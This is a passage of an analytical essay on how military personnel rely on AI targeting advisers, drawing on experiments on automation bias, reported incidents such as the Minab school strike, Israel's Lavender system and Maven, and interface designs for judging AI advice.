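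Whether such a doubt is justified depends on how accurate the AI and the analysts have been on the kind of target in question. If the AI is less accurate, approving fewer of its strikes is appropriate. If it is just as accurate, the lower approval rate is a bias that lets some genuine targets escape. If both are often wrong, personnel may be approving too many strikes from each, and teaching them to trust the AI as much as the analysts would lead them to approve more mistaken strikes.

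The effect of explanations fits this account. An officer who sees only a recommendation has to judge it largely by its source, while an officer who can read the supporting intelligence has less need to. But equal approval rates do not necessarily mean better decisions, since explanations can also increase reliance on a bad adviser, as they did among the students at Fort Sill. Researchers could test for this by including recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many correct and incorrect ones participants approve.

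Experiments could also separate caution about killing civilians from aversion to AI by having the AI advise against some strikes. Someone who distrusts machines should ignore an AI's warning that a building is full of civilians more often than the same warning from an analyst. Someone who mainly wants to avoid killing civilians should take the warning seriously from either. When the AI only proposes strikes, both would approve fewer of them. The distinction matters because rejecting an adviser is not always safe, as with the hypothetical air-defence officer who rejected the label "airliner" and would have shot down a civilian aircraft.

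### Why the results differ

The four experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each measured something different.

| Experiment | Participants | What the main result measures | Comparison with a human source | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | Changing an answer after right or wrong AI advice | Yes | Reliance rises and then falls with AI background |
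| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Changing a right answer to a wrong one after AI advice | Only for changes of answer in general | Cadets make fewer such errors |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | No | No detectable effect of labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Willingness to approve a strike | Yes | Less approval for AI, especially when expected harm is high |

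The pattern may partly depend on how much participants could check for themselves. The Australians could watch the person on the screen, and the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, so neither group had much reason to care what the label or the teammate was. In the Israeli experiment, the source mattered only when participants had little detail. If this explanation is right, prejudice for or against machines should be strongest in decisions that are hard to verify, such as judging an enemy's intent, and weakest in easily checked ones, such as identifying a vehicle in a clear picture. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in country, task and consequences.

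The consequences of a decision may separately affect how much personnel rely on AI. An error in the aircraft task meant only a wrong answer, while the Israeli scenarios specified how much harm a strike would do. Personnel who imagine having to answer for dead civilians may want a human analyst they can question and who shares the responsibility. That could lower approval of AI-proposed strikes even among people who think the AI is accurate, and the effect might persist even if the system's test scores improved.

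The American cadets had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived, so they could reject it by doing nothing, whereas the Israelis assessed a proposal that another source had prepared. An analyst who reviews labels in Maven is closer to the Israelis' situation and may not have formed an independent answer. The low error rate at West Point could therefore underestimate how often analysts make errors in such work, even if they are as skilled as the cadets.

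Neither military experiment that compared advice from machines and people found that personnel deferred more to the machine. This is reason to doubt that soldiers generally trust AI over people, but it doesn't mean that they use AI safely. After adjustment, the cadets still followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice about aircraft they could have checked.

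## Speed, rank and responsibility in actual operations

Participants in those experiments could reject advice without having to explain why to a superior. Analysts in a war work to deadlines and approval rules that others set, and they may expect more trouble for delaying a good strike than for approving a bad one. They may therefore accept advice they don't believe.

### How an organisation makes acceptance likely

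A time limit can rule out checking even if nobody tells operators to trust the software. Suppose 20 analysts, each on a 12-hour shift, must review 1,000 proposed targets in a day. They have about 14 minutes per target (20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000), or 7 minutes each if two people must check every target separately. If comparing old and new satellite images takes an hour, they can do it for at most 240 targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Staffs could have started work on those targets before the war, so the real time per target is unknown.

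A quota has a similar effect. If an adviser proposes 100 targets, 80 of them genuine, and the commander wants 90, even an analyst who spots every error must approve ten wrong targets. A commander can create this pressure without setting a number, by measuring success by the count of strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

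Blame can separate what is good for the force from what is safe for the analyst. Let *p* be the probability, in the analyst's view, that a recommendation is wrong, *L*ₐ the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and *L*ᵣ the loss from rejecting a right one. Rejecting is better when

*pL*ₐ > (1 − *p*)*L*ᵣ, that is, when *p* > *L*ᵣ / (*L*ₐ + *L*ᵣ)

If a mistaken strike is nine times as bad for the force as a missed target, the analyst should reject any target with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. But suppose the analyst's superiors punish wrongly overruling the software three times as severely as wrongly following it. An analyst protecting their career would then reject only targets with more than a 75 percent chance of being wrong. They would approve a target with a 30 percent chance of error, even if they had judged the software's reliability accurately. In a unit that punishes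 every mistaken strike and never asks about missed targets, analysts would instead reject too many valid targets, which an observer could mistake for algorithm aversion.

Requiring approval from higher ranks adds signatures but may not add checks. If three reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight gets past them all. If the two senior reviewers rely on the junior one's check, half of the errors get through, even though all three have signed. A junior analyst with doubts may also have to raise them with someone who has already briefed the target to a general.

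Automation bias is a fault in the judgement of someone who is free to reject the advice. An order or procedure that requires acceptance can produce the same record of approvals even when operators judge the advice correctly. To distinguish the two causes, an investigator could ask whether the operator would have passed the same proposal from a human analyst under the same rule, and whether the operator would have accepted it without the rule. The remedies also differ, because training analysts to be more sceptical achieves little if they already doubted the advice but had no authority to stop it from being followed. The two causes can also combine if a commander who overrates the software writes a rule requiring subordinates to accept its advice.

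### A nuclear cargo that did not exist

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN said in September that the report was wrong and that AI had helped to produce it. The story, Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), relies on four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

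An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to the summary in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

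Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look into the report until just before the operation, when they discovered how the analyst had made it and called off the boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. The command and the Pentagon declined to comment.

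*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the episode as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, but the paper also acknowledges that CNN's account does not establish exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have believed the answer, or may have had doubts but no time to resolve them.

Automation bias is a poor description of what happened higher up, because the officers who planned the boarding apparently didn't know that a chatbot was involved and so can't have deferred to it because it was a machine. They relied on an analyst and a familiar type of document. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, uses the term *transitive trust* for confidence in a system that derives from confidence in a person who knows it. Its example is a machine that packed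 parachutes for the French army. Parachute regiments lost confidence when the machine arrived, and regained it after the army made the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed. The supervisor knew the machine and shared the risk. In the case of the ship, the officers' trust in the analyst extended to a chatbot that they didn't know about and that the analyst may not have understood.

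Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to say where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources. Senior leaders had also encouraged wider use of AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" with military AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. The CNN account doesn't show that this influenced the analyst. But when a force urges everyone to use AI and lets the results circulate in a standard format without a clear label, one person's mistake is more likely to become official.

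### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 180. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

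The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by early December 2026. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Admiral Cooper, who heads the command, said on 19 May that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. The public evidence therefore consists of satellite images and what anonymous officials have told journalists.

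*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, an investigation by Bloomberg. Officials involved in the inquiry described old intelligence, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI as joint causes, and the Pentagon has made no public finding against the software, so the headline overstates the article's content. The table combines this account with Amnesty International's dating of the wall, which Livingstone cites, and a July CNN report.

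| Date | What people or systems recorded | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2013 and 2017 | Satellite images showed a new wall and separate entrances dividing the school from the base | US databases continued to list the whole compound as military |
| 2018 | An image showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings | The listing stayed the same |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed the changes and logged them | The entry went into a system with no link to the main intelligence database |
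| Early 2026 | Alerts in the target-development platform warned that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date | Commanders approved the strike lists without having it re-verified, CNN's sources said |

The data were poor partly because the force had chosen to attack targets that US intelligence had neglected. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated information that officers turned into coordinates, according to a New York Times report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump goal that resulted in deadly school attack questioned as priority*. President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, but the agency had historically concentrated on other subjects, such as Iran's missiles and China. Officers ordered to strike neglected targets quickly were likely to rely on old information.

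Central Command also lacked staff who might have caught the error. Hegseth had ordered cuts that shrank its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that field reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Accounts of the software's role conflict. According to Bloomberg, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not do so for Minab. If that expectation led them to check the intelligence less, they made an error of omission by relying on the lack of an alert. Their mental model of Maven also differed from the manufacturer's. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

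CNN's three sources describe almost the reverse. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), warnings to re-verify old intelligence did appear, and senior officers ignored them for "expediency". Harici's summary of the same CNN report describes intense pressure to designate targets rapidly in the opening days. On this account, commanders overrode a correct warning from a machine rather than over-relying on one. It wasn't algorithm aversion either, because by these accounts they ignored the warning to save time and would presumably have ignored a human analyst who asked for another week.

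Both versions could be true of different people. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one Central Command's staff used, or only on the screens of those who approved the lists. An alert that a file is old also differs from a warning that a building is a school. Without the inquiry's report, outsiders can't tell who saw what.

In a third version, the failure occurred before anyone consulted an adviser. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI. Reviewers who had only the outdated file and no new images to compare would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. In that case, they may have reasoned soundly from wrong information. It is unclear whether anyone asked for images to be compared.

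Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. But the error at Minab seems to have concerned what a building was used for, which the database had wrong, rather than a failure to recognise an object in a picture. Even a model that recognised every object correctly could have confirmed that there was a building at those coordinates without detecting the database error.

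### More checks on the intelligence

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps.

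How much this helps depends on the new check's sources. If it uses the same database as the old check, it will repeat the database's mistakes, just as an officer and an adviser who rely on the same false transponder code will both misidentify the aircraft. A check that also used commercial satellite images, public maps or the separate system that held the 2019 note might have found the school.

Finding a problem also helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. If the software flags 300 of 1,000 targets and each takes two hours to verify, a force needs 600 hours of analysts' time or a commander willing to postpone those strikes. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at the start of the war had neither the time nor the patience for this, and would have ignored better alerts too. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus,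 argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would at least take part of the decision away from the officers under the most pressure to continue.

The new functions may also lead staff to expect Maven to flag stale intelligence, as some personnel reportedly did before the functions were added. Staff who know that Maven now checks for it have more reason to assume that a file it has not flagged is current. Whether they should depends on how many stale files it misses, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published a figure.

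### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The dispute over Israel's Lavender system is about whether officers deferred to a machine or followed their commanders' rules. Lavender identified suspected members of Hamas as possible targets. Keating recounts a 2024 report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, although the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Some of the magazine's anonymous intelligence sources said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

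The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the sources are right about the 20 seconds, one officer could check 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. With an error rate of 10 percent, 100 of those people would be wrongly listed. Confirming that the target was male would remove any women among them but none of the men, however alert the officer was. Because the check could not find most of the errors, a high approval rate would be weak evidence of how much the officer trusted Lavender.

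The magazine's reporting also supports an explanation that relies less on deference. According to its sources, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The army then authorised officers to use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. On this account, commanders had an estimate of the error rate, decided that they could tolerate it, and wrote rules to match, so officers who approved a name in 20 seconds were carrying out that decision.

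This would make the commanders fairly well calibrated, in that they expected roughly the error rate their own test had found. Knowing how often the adviser is wrong wouldn't make their decision lawful or right, because accepting one wrong name in ten also involves a judgement about how much a mistaken killing matters. We also don't know how the staff established who really belonged to Hamas. If they used the same kind of intelligence as Lavender, the true error rate may have been higher than their sample suggested.

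The Israeli experiment on strike approvals can't show how much the rules mattered, because no superior had authorised its participants to accept a list. To find out, researchers would need records of how often the same officers rejected targets before and after the authorisation. The army has not released such records.

### Maven in Somalia

Comparing civilian harm before and after a force began to use an AI adviser might show the adviser's effect. Shabibi (2026) tried this in *Maven's dawn*, for the monitoring group Airwars. Katrina Manson reported that Maven's image-recognition models reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the models were introduced, with no evidence that they had reduced it.

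The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The title describes an order of events, but readers may infer that AI caused the rise. Other things changed at about the same time. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

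Total harm can also rise because there are more strikes. If 30 strikes kill 6 civilians in one period and 60 strikes kill 12 in the next, deaths have doubled but each strike is as dangerous as before. Even a higher rate per strike could result from looser rules, different kinds of target or better reporting of deaths. Researchers can remove some of these influences by using a comparison area where forces did not have the software:

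estimated effect = (Somalia after − Somalia before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If deaths per strike rose from 0.20 to 0.35 in Somalia and from 0.20 to 0.30 in the comparison area, Maven's estimated effect would be 0.05 deaths per strike, a third of the increase in Somalia. This estimate is valid only if deaths per strike would have changed by the same amount in both places without Maven, which is a strong assumption about two different wars. Iraq and Syria would be poor comparisons because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia.

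Another obstacle is that the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified. If it assisted only a fifth of the strikes in the example and had no effect on the others, an average effect of 0.05 extra deaths per strike would mean 0.25 extra deaths per assisted strike. If it assisted none of the strikes that killed civilians, something else caused the increase.

The analysis is more useful as a test of the claim that AI makes targeting more precise. Anyone who makes that claim about Somalia has to explain why harm didn't fall. Looser rules could have outweighed a real improvement in precision, so the result doesn't refute the claim, but the burden of proof remains with those who make it.

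A single strike shows more clearly how a detection can lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. The software may have detected the vehicle correctly, but someone still had to decide whether it was a threat, in the middle of a raid and with most surveillance pointed elsewhere.

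### Trust in the whole command system

These cases support the view that an armed force can't make an adviser safe by improving only the software or its operator. Balis and O'Neill divide trust in military AI into five parts: the purpose for which a force uses it, the data that go in, the way the system processes them, the output, and the surrounding organisation. They regard the organisation as the hardest part and arguably the most critical. They also describe the parts as multiplicative, so that

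overall trust = purpose × data × process × output × organisation

and a zero anywhere makes the total zero. They attach no units to this, but it expresses the idea of a bottleneck. If four parts score 0.9 and the data score 0.2, the total is 0.13. Perfecting the output raises it only to 0.15, while doubling the score for data raises it to 0.26.

The Minab strike exposes a weakness in the formula, which multiplies how much people trust each part. The people who approved the strike may have trusted the data a great deal, so their scores could have been high throughout. A force needs instead to multiply how far each part deserves trust, which is harder to find out than how people feel about it.

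In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that knowledge in a modern headquarters emerges from people, models, displays and communications working together, rather than residing in any one commander or analyst. A force should therefore judge how well the whole arrangement fits its environment, including whether feedback improves its decisions over time. A fast system that learns slowly would do badly by this measure, as would one in which an analyst notices a school in 2019 but the target list still shows a naval base in 2026. That failure could happen without anyone being careless, and a more accurate model would not have connected the two databases.

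The objection is that if knowledge belongs to the whole system, everyone in it can claim not to have known. The analyst relied on the database, the commander on the analyst and the manufacturer on the customer's data. Balis and O'Neill don't resolve this, since they expressly leave legal and ethical questions aside. They do mention computer scientist Joanna Bryson's position that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that humans answer for its failures. Pfaff would keep commanders and staffs in charge of judgements and risks, but a commander who sees the battle through the system has less independent information on which to base those judgements.

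The Minab inquiry shows that the worry is practical. An official told CNN that the delay after April arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That may be accurate, but it could justify delay indefinitely, because investigators can always find another layer. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more simply that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies regardless of how many databases an attacker has.

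Explaining an error and assigning responsibility for it are separate tasks, though, and studying the whole system can help with both. An inquiry that looks only at the last person to approve a target will tend to blame a junior officer who had 14 minutes to decide. A broader inquiry may identify other people whose decisions contributed, such as a senior officer who waived a warning or an official who cut a team from ten people to one. To be able to hold such people to account, a force has to record at the time who set the pace, who saw each alert and who chose to go ahead.

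## Interface designs that help operators judge advice

A better screen can help an operator who has enough time and the authority to delay a strike, but it would not have given the analysts in those wars either one. Different designs prevent different errors, and a screen that makes operators less likely to follow wrong advice may also make them more likely to reject correct advice.

### Recording a judgement before showing advice

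An interface can require operators to commit to an answer before they see the advice, so they cannot simply copy it. This requirement is meant to keep them from anchoring on the advice. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think, as a checklist does in medicine.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the pictures. In the plain designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, workers had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

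| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forced thinking cut over-reliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the pictures, so a 19-point gain on those pictures should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The smaller rise implies that forced thinking lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points on the pictures where the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them.

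Medical experiments show a similar trade-off. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, 11 in healthcare and 5 in national security, with 19,774 participants in total. In one comparison, doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. Doctors who judged first tended to stick to their own answer if the AI's differed, and risked becoming complacent if it matched. The review selected studies of automation bias and over-reliance, so it can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance.

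*Beyond AI advice* measured how often people changed their answers when they disagreed with an AI. Across its ten civilian datasets, they adopted the AI's answer in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. If the officer on the warship behaved this way, joint accuracy would be 83.4 percent, lower than the AI's 85 percent alone.

The paper proposes that the person and the AI judge separately, and that a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks ties. In simulations using the recorded decisions, this design raised accuracy by about 4.5 points over ordinary advice. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements when the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, the warship's accuracy would reach 85.7 percent, but its crew would also accept more of the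 AI's wrong answers. The gain would not be worth that if those answers are mostly false "hostile" labels.

An officer who is already watching the track can record a first judgement in a few seconds. An analyst with a thousand detections to review needs far longer, and judging each from scratch gives up much of the time the software was meant to save. Tie-breakers were needed in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A commander facing an incoming missile would not have time to judge that many detections from scratch or to wait for a tie-breaker.

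### When the advice arrives

Delaying the advice is a milder way to let people look for themselves. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a study funded by the British defence laboratory Dstl. Seventeen paid volunteers, on average 24 years old, watched a dim virtual landscape from a drone. A marker on each object turned red if the AI classified the object as a target and blue if not, and the volunteers had 2.5 seconds to respond.

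| | Instant AI, 78% reliable | AI delayed by 0.9–1.6 seconds, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall accuracy these figures imply | 79% | 87% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice caused "blind compliance". That is too strong, because participants were sometimes right when the AI was wrong. Speed and reliability also changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay. People might follow a more reliable AI more often, in which case the delay helped more than the difference in results suggests. Even so, participants with the slower AI did worse overall than the AI would have done alone.

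The researchers also combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. When the AI was wrong, teams of eight were right 74 percent of the time with the fast AI and 100 percent with the slow one. The researchers attribute the difference to less correlated errors among people using the slow AI. But if eight people made independent errors and were each right 61 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right only about 73 percent of the time. The researchers weighted the teams' votes by response time, which may explain much of the gap between 73 and 100 percent.

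A one-second delay used up between a third and two thirds of the time available in the drone task, but it would be trivial for an officer with two minutes. The time left to decide also matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 40 people in which participants trusted their own judgement more when they had a longer look before seeing the advice, and anchored on the advice more when they had less time to decide after seeing it.

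### What "90 percent sure" means

A confidence display is meant to help operators tell a guess from a near-certainty. It is calibrated if 90 percent of the labels marked "90 percent" turn out to be right.

Suppose the warship's adviser labels 1,000 aircraft and gets 850 right. The table compares two displays for the same labels.

| Labels | Right | Calibrated display | Overconfident display |
|---|---|---|---|
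| 500 | 475 | 95% | 99% |
| 250 | 200 | 80% | 95% |
| 250 | 175 | 70% | 90% |

The officer correctly identifies 80 percent of the aircraft in each group and, in a disagreement, follows the label only if it shows more than 80 percent confidence. With the calibrated display, the officer follows the 500 most certain labels and gets 475 right, then judges the rest alone and gets 400 right, for a joint accuracy of 87.5 percent. With the overconfident display, the officer follows every label, and joint accuracy is 85 percent.

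Besides being calibrated, the confidence numbers must separate right labels from wrong ones, which researchers call *discrimination*. If 85 percent of a display's labels were right, showing 85 percent for every aircraft would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the officer decide which labels to follow.

Language models make advice harder to judge. They write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so a sentence's fluency reflects how well its words fit together. A model can write "the convoy belongs to the 4th Brigade" just as smoothly from no reports as from three. Human analysts would probably hesitate if they were guessing, so readers are used to taking smooth wording as a sign of knowledge.

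A model's internal probabilities can also mislead. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three confidence signals for the same 554 answers by GPT-4.1, an older model, in a puzzle task. The best signal overall was a belief that the researchers elicited separately from the answer. They also report a *temperature* of 16.5. Dividing a model's raw scores by this number makes its probabilities less extreme. In a choice between two answers, it would turn 99.99 percent into about 64 percent.

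Even accurate confidence information helps only if people use it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no improvement from confidence information in a defence-related task of managing uninhabited vehicles. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. However, *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on housing estimates in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust.

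Operators can read a confidence score in a moment. Most of the work falls to the developer, who must check many past labels at each level of confidence. If 90 out of 100 labels were right, the true accuracy rate could still plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent. A commander in a new theatre, or facing an enemy that has changed its disguises, may have no relevant record and so shouldn't rely on the score.

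### Explaining the output

Explanations are supposed to help operators accept well-reasoned advice and reject poorly reasoned advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law school entrance questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw the words that had influenced the answer or a short argument for it.

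All the human-AI teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89 percent when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, although the drop in accuracy did not appear on book reviews.

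An explanation can do this because it usually presents only the case for the recommended answer. An AI that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher can still highlight the long body and large wheels. Checking whether those features distinguish a launcher from a bus takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often skip this check and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

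Overall accuracy can hide the problem. The two acceptance rates from the warship example, *a* for right advice and *b* for wrong advice, reveal it. The ability to tell right advice from wrong is

*d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. At the rates in *Beyond AI advice*, *a* is 34 percent and *b* is 20 percent, so *d′* is about 0.43. Suppose an explanation raises *a* to 50 percent and *b* to 33 percent. *d′* hardly changes, so people are no better at judging advice. But the warship's joint accuracy rises from 83.4 to 84.5 percent, simply because the officer now follows a more accurate partner more often. If the AI were right only 70 percent of the time, the same explanation would lower joint accuracy from 80.0 to 79.1 percent.

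More recent civilian experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to improve judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that the type of explanation changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

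Research on operators is more encouraging. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which people were better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice when they had more information about an automated system's reasoning. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* says that such information typically helps people use advice better, but also cites studies that found no benefit and a case where people agreed with the machine too readily.

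The difference may arise because operators in such tasks can check the information against the decision. A projected route shows whether a vehicle will arrive in time, while a highlighted word shows only what influenced the AI. If so, an explanation should be judged by how quickly it helps operators find an error. The same standard would apply to the explanations that closed the gap between human and AI sources in the Israeli experiments.

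Explanations need not slow people down. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people managing simulated vehicles decided faster and reported less workload when they had more supporting information, though it improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. But Romeo and Conti cite evidence that complex explanations add mental load. A commander with 20 seconds to decide can use a route drawn on a map but doesn't have time to work through three paragraphs of reasoning.

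### Evidence against the recommendation

Showing the best case for another answer is meant to correct this one-sidedness. Bansal and colleagues tested two displays that did this. One always showed the case for each of the AI's two most likely answers. The other, an *adaptive* display, showed both cases only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and otherwise explained just the recommended answer.

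The threshold worked well as a warning. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 the AI was least certain about contained seven of its eight errors. As the researchers had hoped, people who saw the adaptive display agreed with the AI less often in these cases. But their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

The counter-argument also takes time to read, and giving it equal space every time could make a 95 percent label look like a 50 percent one. It is most useful when the adviser is unsure and the operator has time to investigate. Under severe time pressure, the display would have to use a short warning instead, such as "altitude does not fit".

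### The source and age of the data

An operator who sees only a conclusion may not realise that it rests on one old report, or that two apparent confirmations come from the same source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that clickable sources increased people's reliance on a language model's correct answers and reduced their reliance on its incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, although contradictions within an explanation reduced over-reliance when people noticed them.

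None of these experiments tested a display of the data's age, but there is a strong case for one in military command. Madison and colleagues expect headquarters to work with intermittent communications, and propose that people check incoming data for deception. If a database correctly recorded a building as military ten years ago, and such buildings have a 3 percent chance of changing use each year, the chance that the record is still right is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 percent. A system that displays 95 percent because it has matched the building to the record perfectly leaves out the chance that the record is outdated. Maven's new checks for outdated intelligence address the same problem.

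An operator can read a record's date almost instantly, but may need minutes to open the source and longer to find newer images. A commander who can't wait can still treat an old record as a reason to choose a less drastic action.

### Letting the system decline to answer

An AI adviser that must identify every contact will produce guesses for contacts unlike any in its training data. Allowing it to answer "no identification" is meant to keep those guesses from reaching the operator.

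The right threshold depends on the operator as well as the AI. Let *h* be the officer's accuracy and *c* the adviser's accuracy on a given kind of aircraft, with *a* and *b* as before. If their errors are independent, advice improves the officer's decisions on average only when

(1 − *h*)*ca* > *h*(1 − *c*)*b*

If an officer is right 80 percent of the time and accepts 34 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice, the adviser should speak only when *c* exceeds 70 percent. An officer who was better at spotting wrong advice could benefit from advice with a lower *c*.

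The experiments described here did not test this design with operators. It would not prevent confident errors, because the adviser would not decline to answer in those cases. It also returns work to people at the hardest moments. If ten unfamiliar aircraft approached at once, a crew might prefer ten doubtful labels to none. Operators could also read a blank space as "nothing to worry about", so the display should state that the system could not identify the aircraft.

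### The officer's new screen

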